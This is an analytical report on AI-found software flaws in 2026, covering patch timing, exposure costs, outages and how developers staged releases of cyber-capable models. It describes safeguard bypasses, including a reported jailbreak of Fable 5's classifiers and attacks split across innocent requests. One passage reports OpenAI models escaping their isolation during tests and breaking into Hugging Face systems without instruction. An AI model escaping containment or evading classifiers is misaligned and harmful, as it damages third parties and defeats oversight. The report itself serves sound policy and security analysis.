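There is less evidence of harm from GLM-5.3 itself. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed in early October, more than a month after the model's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is weak evidence of safety, because victims rarely learn which model an attacker used, and someone running a downloaded copy leaves no records with a developer. By the end of the month, after a series of critical disclosures that included PHP2Shell, Lambert was reconsidering his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

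### Can open-source projects still keep a flaw secret?

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, thinks secrecy is failing even before a fix is released. His example is a flaw in Cohttp, a component for building web servers, that let strangers read files the server's owner had not meant to share. According to OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), maintainers received a report on 11 August 2026, published a proposed fix for discussion on 14 August and released it on 20 August. Madhavapeddy, quoted in Willison's *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), says his website began receiving probes for this kind of flaw about ten minutes after the proposed fix became public.

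Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code for security fixes. That is plausible, but the probes don't prove it, because scanners try this common type of attack on websites all the time and some would have arrived on an ordinary day too. The account also doesn't mention a successful break-in. The speed is believable for a flaw like this one, which an attacker can test with a single web request, whereas a browser exploit took GLM-5.3 at least 12 hours.

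In a second experiment, he told his own AI agents only roughly what the flaw was about, and they were able to locate it. Claude Fable refused the task, but the refusal gave no protection because he could switch to DeepSeek V4 Pro, another capable model without the same restriction.

This is one person's test of one fairly simple flaw, and the tester already knew the answer and could recognise it. ExploitGym gives the result some support, since models that Wang and colleagues pointed at one flaw often found another nearby. A vague hint may be enough because it shows the attacker where to spend computing time.

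Madhavapeddy therefore argues that open-source projects need to change how they handle security reports. Many of them rely on embargoes, the periods of secrecy in coordinated disclosure. When Anthropic shortened its own deadlines, it cited the risk that someone else will find the same flaw, and the security researcher Himanshu Anand makes the same point in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Open projects also have trouble acting on a secret without giving it away. PentesterLab (2026) compares them to Allied commanders in the Second World War, who sometimes didn't act on decoded German messages so that the Germans wouldn't realise their code was broken.

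Some embargoes have already become very short. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes two Linux kernel flaws that became public long before the usual 90 days were up, one after just over a week.

One proposed response to these failures is better secrecy. Ament and colleagues advise projects to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, to ship them sooner, and to avoid publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. Madhavapeddy's proposals are similar. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) summarizes them as private development, continuous releases and filters that block attacks before users install the fix. Another reader objects that a change in a team's behaviour can reveal that it is working on something. That seems right for a small project whose every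 change is public, but an attacker who notices such a change still knows much less than one who can read the fix.

The embargo on the PHP flaws held for almost two months, but Calif and Wiz had found one of the flaws independently, so an attacker with similar tools might have too. According to a Wiz timeline reproduced by Willison (2026), Wiz had confirmed by 21 August that the first flaw could be used to take over sites running Drupal and WordPress, two widely used website systems. Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August, but PHP did not acknowledge the reports until 21 September, about halfway through the embargo. A faster response would have made the embargo safer without disadvantaging anyone.

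Small projects may not be able to respond faster. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone. The project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in 2026, and about three quarters contained something worth examining. In a comment on Hacker News, he said he had considered merging fixes into the public code before the next release, because keeping a dozen of them on private branches was so much work. That would save him time, but it would also show anyone watching the project which flaws were still unfixed in the released version.

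PentesterLab had argued a few months earlier that AI gave defenders the edge, because it helps maintainers understand reports, write patches and ship them faster. AI can speed up both attacks and fixes. A project that can write, test and release a fix within a day or two gives attackers little time to use what they learn from it. Slower projects can adapt by waiting to publish fixes until users can install them. The Firefox and OCaml cases are good evidence against publishing fixes earlier than that, but much weaker evidence against embargoes that stay private, which still give maintainers time to write a fix even if they can no longer count on 90 days.

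Keeping development private can't protect people once a fix is released. The Windows test shows that a capable model can read a fix even when the source code is secret, so users' safety then depends on how quickly they install it. Ament and colleagues are most worried about phones and home routers, which often don't get an update for weeks or months.

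## What does the interval cost, and what does hurrying cost?

Leaving a phone without updates for two months does its owner no extra harm if nobody attacks it in that time. The harm from the exposure interval depends on how many systems are vulnerable, how often attackers break into them, and how much damage each break-in does. Shortening the interval also has drawbacks, because hurried fixes can break working systems, and a developer that holds back a model to give defenders time also keeps its benefits from everyone else.

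### The cost of an open day

Count the days from the release of a fix. Let N be the number of systems with the flaw, S(t) the share of them still open on day t, a(t) the chance that attackers break into a given open system that day, and L the average loss per break-in. The expected cost is

C = N × L × Σ a(t) × S(t),

where the sum runs over every day on which attacks are possible. Before the fix exists, S(t) is 1. The formula slightly overstates the cost if attackers break into a large share of the systems, because it can count the same system twice.

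Suppose owners patch half of the remaining open systems every 43 days, which was Verizon's median time to a full fix in 2025. Then the share of systems still open after t days is S(t) = 2^(−t/43), and a system stays open for an average of 43/ln 2 days, or about 62. If attacks start 28.5 days after the fix is released and continue at a steady rate, many owners will have patched before the first attack, and the average system is exposed to attack for about 39 days. If attacks start 7 days before the fix, the average is 69 days.

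| Owners patch half of the open systems every | Attacks start 28.5 days after the fix | Attacks start 7 days before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 39 dangerous days | 69 dangerous days |
| 14 days | 5 dangerous days | 27 dangerous days |

If there are 1,000 systems, attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of breaking into each open one, and each break-in loses $50,000, then each dangerous day would cost $50,000. The total would be about $2.0 million for 39 days, $3.5 million for 69 and $1.4 million for 27. When attacks start early, faster patching saves more money but also leaves more of the loss in place, and nobody can patch during the 7 days before the fix.

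The two start dates are the 2025 means from Rapid7 and Mandiant, which aren't directly comparable. The example shows how the cost changes with each assumption, but it isn't an estimate of what a typical flaw costs.

The assumption of a steady attack rate matters most. In the PaperCut campaign, almost all the damage came in two days, starting on the fourth day after the warning. If a single wave of attacks came on day 4, the damage would depend on the share of systems still unpatched that day, which is 94% with a 43-day half-life and 82% with a 14-day one. Patching three times as fast would prevent only about an eighth of the break-ins. If the same wave came on day 60, the shares would be 38% and 5%, and faster patching would prevent most of the break-ins.

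### The slowest machines

The example also leaves out the long tail in Qualys's records. In the latest cycle, half of the machines had the fix after about 18 days. If the remaining machines were always patched at the same rate, each machine would be open for 26 days on average. Drawing straight lines between the published points instead gives an average of about 70 open days in the first year alone.

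Most of the difference comes from the fifth of machines that were still open on day 91, which account for more than three-quarters of the year's open days. Patching the other machines twice as fast would have cut the average by about 8 days, while fixing or disconnecting all the remaining machines on day 91 would have cut it by more than 30. Using the previous cycle's safer figure for the end of the year lowers the total only from 70 days to about 66.

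A day of exposure may matter more or less on a machine that is slow to be patched than on one that is patched quickly. A forgotten test server may hold nothing of value, while another slowly patched machine may run a company's finances and be the most expensive to lose. Attackers' interest in a flaw also changes over time. The formula can allow for both by giving each group of machines its own a and L, but hardly anyone has the data to do this.

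### How little anyone knows about losses

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use a similar formula for a whole type of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They calculate expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The share of systems still open to attack would be part of the chance of success. They then estimate how AI changes each factor, and find that it raises expected damage in seven of nine scenarios.

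Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts for estimates for one of those scenarios. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance of success. Language models role-playing experts often gave lower estimates of AI's effect on these quantities than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which is sensible because a tenfold error in the damage estimate causes a tenfold error in the result.

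Murray and colleagues cite a total for all cybercrime in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Dividing that by the number of break-ins wouldn't give L, because the total includes many crimes that have nothing to do with unpatched flaws. Losses from individual attacks usually become public only when a company has to report them or ends up in court. For example, attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax about two months after a fix for the flaw came out in March 2017, and in 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement of at least $575 million. By contrast, GreyNoise could count PaperCut's victims but had no figure for what they lost.

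A few huge losses can dominate the average. If one break-in in 10,000 costs $575 million and the rest cost $10,000 each, the mean is about $67,500. A researcher who collects 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of finding none of the $575 million losses and concluding that the average is $10,000. So the $50,000 in the example could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the comparisons between patching speeds are more reliable than the dollar totals.

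### The outages of November 2026

Hurrying can also do damage. Many people thought they saw this in mid-November 2026, when several large American systems failed within six days.

| Date | System | Cause its operator gave | Was a security fix involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | a hidden defect from a July update | unknown |
| 13 November | air traffic network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | installation of a new router on a flawed fibre line | apparently not |
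| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's banking services | a software bug in a hardware system at the bank | unknown |
| 17 November | classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | scheduled routine maintenance | unknown |

Microsoft has given the most technical detail. The July update changed the servers that pass traffic to its email service. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the update had passed load tests, but the tests focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was milder. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three conditions coincided on 12 November: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. As each server failed, its traffic moved to the next one and overloaded it. At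 the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Engineers couldn't simply undo a change that was months old. They needed about 15 hours to write and install a correction, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026).

Microsoft also released an unusually large number of security fixes that July, but nobody has shown that the faulty update was one of them or that Microsoft rushed it. Even a team that isn't rushing can make the mistake of testing on the wrong hardware.

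The FAA's failure fits the theory worst. Its head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician had forced through the installation of a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, although it was having trouble connecting (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). An earlier attempt on 21 October had failed. The router then flooded the network with messages, which disrupted radar and communications at 17 control centres and led the FAA to stop departures nationwide for more than four hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the telecom provider had required the change from copper to fibre (Silverman, *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop*, 2026).

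Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the contractor L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the manufacturer maintains that the device worked as the installer had configured it. Either way, the outage came from a failed equipment upgrade and had no obvious connection to AI-found flaws. A misconfigured router caused an FAA outage in 2009, long before AI models were finding flaws. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights this time, though the ground stop didn't directly cause all of them.

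JPMorgan and the NSA said much less. The bank's spokesman said that the bug wasn't "cyber-related" and that other banks had trouble only with transactions involving Chase (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). The NSA described a "temporary degradation" during maintenance (McAfee, 2026, *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*). Maintenance often includes installing security patches, so both statements are compatible with a faulty patch, but neither mentions one.

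The claim that fixes for AI-found flaws caused the US outages comes mainly from the Washington Sun. Three anonymous people told the newspaper that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately given members of Congress this explanation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, summarises the report but notes that her publication, The Next Web, couldn't verify it. As a reason to take it seriously, she points out that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. In Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), outside experts thought the link likely.

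Government officials were less consistent. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no evidence that the outages were connected, but also that patching can cause short disruptions. Both statements could be true, because organisations under the same pressure can each break their own systems without any technical link between them. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a different explanation from the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, who said that new technology had overwhelmed very old computer systems.

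The newspaper's account is plausible for JPMorgan and the NSA, where the sources claimed direct knowledge of what each had told Congress. It is unproven for Microsoft and probably wrong for the FAA. The executives also had some reason to prefer this account, since a hurried security fix sounds more responsible than an ordinary bug. Records of what each organisation changed, when the change became available and which tests it skipped would settle the matter, but none of the four has published them.

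### Can AI write the fixes?

If people can't write and check patches fast enough, AI models might help. The password-manager company 1Password tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws that became public in spring 2026, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Chrome. Both models had the safeguards meant for vetted security workers. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, chose flaws whose official fixes changed several parts of the program because they wanted hard cases that the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

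In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), each model made 540 attempts at each flaw, with different tools and instructions. Some of the instructions were deliberately wrong. The researchers removed 400 attempts in which the model appeared to look up the official fix, which left 6,080 patches to grade.

| Result | Share of patches |
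|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Even with carefully checked information about the flaw, the models' patches succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 15% when the information was wrong. More than a third of the successful patches blocked one route to the dangerous code but left that code in place, so an attacker who finds another route can use the same flaw again. In one case, the models filtered certain characters out of users' input when they should have replaced the component that made the input dangerous.

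Each attempt at a patch cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a 26% success rate, that is roughly $8 to $11 per good patch. Working out which patches are good costs more. Suppose a reviewer approves all the good patches and rejects 90% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 patches, the reviewer would approve 26 good ones and about 7 flawed ones, so more than a fifth of the approved patches would be flawed.

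These rates probably understate how often AI-written patches succeed in general. The test used difficult flaws, default settings and some misleading instructions, and newer models may do better. 1Password acknowledges that its limits on cost and tools may have held the models back. But the models graded the patches, with people reviewing cases where the two disagreed, so errors that both models missed could have inflated the rates. Success also varied a lot among the six flaws. Anthropic replied that teams should check patches by running the software, not just by reading the code, and should leave the final review to people who know the program.

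The test is good evidence against installing AI-written patches automatically, but weaker evidence against having a model draft a patch for a maintainer, who can reject it. The time this saves depends on how long checking the draft takes compared with writing a patch from scratch, which 1Password didn't measure.

### The best day to install a patch

In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), Beattie, Arnold and colleagues studied how long administrators should wait before installing a patch. Installing on the first day risks running into defects that nobody has noticed yet, while waiting lets administrators learn from other people's trouble but leaves them exposed to attack for longer. Using records of patches that vendors had later corrected or withdrawn, they concluded that 10 and 30 days after release were good times to install.

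A simplified version of the calculation shows why the best day to patch moves. Suppose a new patch has a 5% chance of containing a serious defect that would cost the administrator $20,000, and other users find half of the remaining defects each week. As before, a break-in costs $50,000 and the daily chance of one is 1 in 1,000, so each week of waiting costs $350 in expected losses from attacks. The first week of waiting cuts the chance of a defect from 5% to 2.5%, which saves an expected $500. The second week would save only $250, less than the $350 it costs, so the administrator should wait one week.

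| Daily chance of a break-in | Chance that the patch is bad | Best time to install |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | after about a month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | after about a week |
| 1 in 500 | 5% | at once |
| 1 in 500 | 10% | after about a week |

In general, the best day to install a patch is when the expected harm from one more day of attacks equals the harm that one more day of other people's testing would prevent. Faster attackers make that day earlier, and less reliable patches make it later. The last row shows that doubling both risks leaves the best day unchanged. AI may be increasing both risks, by helping attackers write exploits sooner and by putting maintainers under pressure to release fixes with less testing. So it isn't obvious that every organisation should now install every patch immediately.

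The answer also varies by system. A public web server is easy to attack and usually easy to restore, so its owner should patch quickly. An air traffic network is harder to reach, and an outage can ground thousands of flights, so its operator should test patches for longer before installing them. CISA's new directive follows roughly this logic. Hurrying only the urgent patches is still practical, because urgent flaws have increased far less than flaws overall, according to a recount that Lichtenberg cites.

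Real attacks are harder to plan around than the one in the example. A PaperCut customer who planned to wait a week would have waited too long. Waiting also works only if someone else installs the patch first and finds its defects. If every organisation waits a week, those defects will still be there when they all install it. A large organisation can avoid this by installing the patch on a small share of its own machines first, and can protect the rest in the meantime with a firewall rule or some other barrier.

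Some defects also take too long to appear for a delay to catch them. Microsoft's July update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, so waiting a week or a month would not have revealed the problem. For defects like that, being able to undo a change quickly helps more than a delay.

### What it costs to hold a model back

An AI developer faces a similar choice when it considers delaying a model to give defenders time. During the delay, users go without whatever the new model does better than the best one they can already use. That loss may be small for someone writing emails and large for someone whose research depends on the improvement.

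Suppose a million people would each gain $10 a week from the new model. Delaying it then costs $10 million a week. At $50,000 per break-in, each week of delay would have to prevent 200 break-ins to be worthwhile. Preventing a campaign on the scale of PaperCut, with 440 compromised systems, would justify a delay of about two weeks. But PaperCut's attacker used a model from DeepSeek, so keeping some other company's model private would not have prevented that campaign.

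The developer also loses revenue, but this shouldn't simply be added to the users' loss. If a user pays $4 a week for something worth $14, the user gains $10 and the developer receives $4, from which it must pay for the computing. Only what remains after those costs is a further loss to society, and if the user would otherwise have paid a competitor, part of that is just a transfer between companies. The revenue matters more for its effect on the decision to release. A developer that releases early keeps the income, while strangers with unpatched servers bear most of the damage from misuse, so a developer that considers only its own finances will tend to release a dangerous model too soon.

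The third cost falls on defenders who don't get early access. A small company's software might contain a serious flaw that the new model could find in an hour. If the company isn't one of the developer's chosen partners, the flaw stays open for the whole delay, and an attacker with another model may find it first. The expected loss is again the number of extra open days times the attack rate times the loss per attack. It is small if attackers have no comparable model during the delay, but if they already have one, withholding the new model leaves these defenders worse equipped than their attackers.

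However, access to a model that finds flaws may help defenders less than it seems to. In a May 2026 update quoted by 1Password, Anthropic wrote that the limit on software security was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them. A maintainer with forty unread reports gains little from a model that produces forty more, but might gain a lot from one that checks reports and tests patches. How much defenders lose when a model is withheld therefore depends heavily on which of its abilities they lack.

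## In what order have AI developers released capabilities and safeguards?

A developer worried about misuse can release a new model with some of its abilities blocked, or give different people different versions. Developers have so far tried six orders for releasing capabilities and safeguards.

| Order | How it works | Dated case |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before any release | Defenders and the public both wait until the protections work | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 |
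| Defenders first | Chosen defenders get the model while everyone else waits | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 |
| Public release with classifiers | Everyone gets the model, but separate programs block its dangerous uses | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 |
| Results only | Users get the model's findings but can't give it instructions | scans with Claude Mythos 5, 21 August 2026 |
| Release first, repair later | Everyone gets the model while its safeguards are still weak | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
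| No release | The company keeps the model to itself or stops training it | OpenAI's largest planned training run, on hold as of 18 August 2026 |

A developer can combine these approaches. Within five months, Anthropic used defender-first access, a public release with classifiers, and results-only access for one family of models.

A developer can add safeguards after release only to the copies of a model that it runs itself. Z.ai can add a classifier to the GLM-5.3 it hosts, but the only remaining protection against misuse of downloaded copies is to patch the systems that someone might attack.

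### Two earlier cases

AI developers were staging releases before models could write exploits. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Because OpenAI was publishing the models for download, waiting was the only real safeguard. The company said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this could mean either that the delay helped or that there had been little danger.

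Anthropic had safeguards running when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It couldn't rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon, so it launched the model under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3, which included classifiers that blocked a narrow range of weapons questions. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed for such protections to be late, in which case the company promised to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Anthropic didn't need that clause for Opus 4.

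### Project Glasswing, from about 50 partners to 200

The Mythos models went through a much longer sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Glasswing's launch |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early Mythos Preview | −42 |
| about March | The first partners start using it | before launch |
| 7 April | Project Glasswing launches with about 50 organisations | 0 |
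| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | 56 |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and partners can upgrade to Mythos 5 | 63 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both new models after a US government order | 66 |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 80 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier | 85 |
| 21 August | Business customers can run scans on Mythos 5 | 136 |

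Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether a Mythos-class model might damage the company's own systems before letting staff use it widely. The company had never before delayed internal use for such a review. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, the public first heard of the model in March through a data leak.

Some partners had Mythos before its official launch. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the launch announcement already included partners' testimonials. Anthropic's own staff first got the model in late February, so these partners probably started using it around March.

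The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They used the model through Anthropic's servers or those of large cloud companies, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, which mattered because Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens (word fragments). It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

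The June expansion filled gaps in the first group. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new organisations came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

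Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The partners, who number about 200, are at most one in a thousand of those. That ratio understates how many could benefit, because a vendor that fixes a flaw can protect all its customers who install the fix.

The length of the defenders' head start depends on whether Fable 5's safeguards work. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to keep its cyber abilities from the public. If they work, the head start continued after Fable 5's release on 9 June. If an attacker could get past them on the first day, the April partners had only the 63 days between Glasswing's launch and that release, the earliest users had perhaps 12 weeks, and the organisations added on 2 June had no more than a week.

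### How Fable 5 reroutes risky requests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists four kinds of request that Fable 5's classifiers look for: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation), and work on building the most advanced language models. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, and the user sees a notice. Software companies that connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal and a reason by default, but can choose to have flagged requests rerouted too.

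Rerouting to Opus 4.8 mainly removes the ability to produce a full exploit, so some risk remains. In Anthropic's Windows test, Opus 4.8 crashed the system almost as often as Mythos Preview but never produced a full exploit. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, which Anthropic relaxes only for vetted defenders.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is an average across all users, so a security researcher may encounter the classifiers every day even if a novelist never notices them.

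Most flagged sessions are probably harmless. If one session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifiers flag 5% of all sessions, they would flag 50,000 out of a million. At most 100 of those could be malicious, so at least 99.8% of flagged sessions would be harmless. The real share of malicious sessions is unknown, but at that flag rate it would have to exceed 2.5% for most flagged sessions to be malicious.

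Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent. It calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. A weak jailbreak may only get an attacker into the margin, where the model's answers are of little use for an attack. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

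A classifier can miss an attack that someone spreads over many innocent-looking requests. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so it can look for such patterns afterwards. This is also a drawback of the safeguard, since some businesses won't want an AI company to store their data.

### One week from "yet to develop" to "robust enough"

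On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it needed highly robust safeguards before a general release, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed them. A week later, it described Fable 5's safeguards as robust enough for a general release.

The work itself must have taken longer than a week. Anthropic says it had been improving the safeguards for months and had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch. Testers in an outside bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

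The two statements may also set different standards. In its 2 June expansion notice, Anthropic described making safeguards both strong and precise as a major challenge. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to be strong, but Anthropic admitted that they weren't precise, and according to the system card, it put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner. If so, Anthropic decided that it could release the model with only half of the problem solved. That is reasonable if most users lose little from the false alarms, but the 2 June notice was still misleading, because a reader planning around it would have expected a much longer wait.

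Commercial pressure may have influenced the timing of the release. Nolan notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for the company's research, told her the timing was largely due to greater confidence in the safeguards. Both could have contributed, and only the company's internal records could show which mattered more.

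### Nineteen days offline

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it blocked access for all users.

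Anthropic then trained another classifier, which blocks the technique in the report more than 99% of the time but also flags ordinary programming requests more often. The fix covered every user as soon as the model came back, whereas software patches take weeks to reach users.

The order also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, whose version was never meant to have the same safeguards. Some US organisations got it back after two weeks, and others were still waiting at the end of June. A bypass of the public version had thus interrupted defenders' access too. A developer that gives defenders and the public different versions of one model should expect this, because a government alarmed by one version has reason to restrict both.

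Anthropic also agreed to give government partners earlier access, before a broad release, to future models that are significantly more capable in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. The government would then test these models before the public gets access, and possibly before most defenders do.

### Results without the model

By August, Anthropic had another way to reach defenders it hadn't vetted. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can talk to the model directly and steer it towards harm. Someone who can receive only a patch or a security alert has much less control over the model.

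In Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers, a user selects a collection of code. Mythos 5 searches it and lists each flaw with its type, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. The user can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. If the user wants help installing a fix, a model the organisation already has access to does that. A person has to approve every patch, which matters because AI-written patches often failed in 1Password's test.

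Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside the tools that hospitals, utilities and banks already use. A small hospital with no staff who could use Mythos 5 directly might still benefit from a product that runs it in the background.

Results-only access still reveals flaws, and a severe flaw in a widely used open-source component is valuable to an attacker. The tests in which models wrote exploits suggest that another model could often write the exploit. Anthropic says the product is for scanning code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code into a private project, so this limit depends on whether the company can recognise the copy or the customer. Results-only access is safer for private code, which an attacker would have to steal before scanning it.

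Anthropic kept a separate route for defenders who need more than results. Its Cyber Verification Program relaxes the safeguards on its less powerful models, Opus and Sonnet, for vetted organisations, and the company said in August that some Mythos-class abilities would follow. It also announced $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software. The credits address part of the problem with Glasswing's small size, but volunteer maintainers still have to find time to use them.

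### OpenAI, Google and Moonshot

OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders is called Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describes OpenAI's approach as similar to Anthropic's, with unrestricted access only for vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. The main difference from Glasswing's first phase is that OpenAI also includes individual researchers, while Anthropic chose organisations for the importance of their software. Including individuals reaches more defenders, but it requires more vetting and creates more chances to approve the wrong person.

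A second OpenAI programme, Daybreak, is also for defenders. OpenAI's *Security* page lists an announcement of Daybreak for Frontline Defenders dated 3 September 2026, two days after a post about the safeguards for Astra, then the company's next major model. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives the reasoning behind such programmes. It calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage that could disappear.

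Astra also shows that the order of steps matters before a model is released outside the company. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk. A model is at that level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

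By then, other OpenAI models had already caused harm from inside the company. During internal tests of their hacking skills, with some safeguards turned off, they got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to attack it. For accidents like this, the exposure interval starts on the laboratory date, because the ability can do damage before any outsider has access. Withholding a release doesn't prevent them, and neither does a classifier that monitors only customer use.

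OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one stage of training its latest planned releases for two weeks, while its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Before resuming, it added stronger isolation and automatic monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. By October, people outside the company were using GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026).

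Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users only, according to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), which ranked it first among the models it had tested on 28 October. A limited release gives defenders first access only if the selected users protect important systems and use the model to do so. A company may also limit a release because it is short of computing power or wants feedback from large customers.

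Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried to limit its model's hacking ability. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model, so it kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Moonshot released the model on 23 October and, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), published the parameters on 4 November.

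For an open-weight model, this kind of safeguard has an advantage over a classifier because it comes with every downloaded copy and users can't simply switch it off. Someone could train the missing material back in, but that takes data and skill. The small drop in the score suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from its general skill with code, which Moonshot couldn't remove without making the model worse at its main task.

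### What the safety frameworks require

Landolt and colleagues observed that the large developers' safety frameworks mostly cover whether to release a model, not how to release it. The frameworks still differ in what they require about the order in which capabilities and safeguards are released.

Anthropic used to promise more firmly that safeguards would come before capabilities. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that in the first version of the policy, from 2023, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

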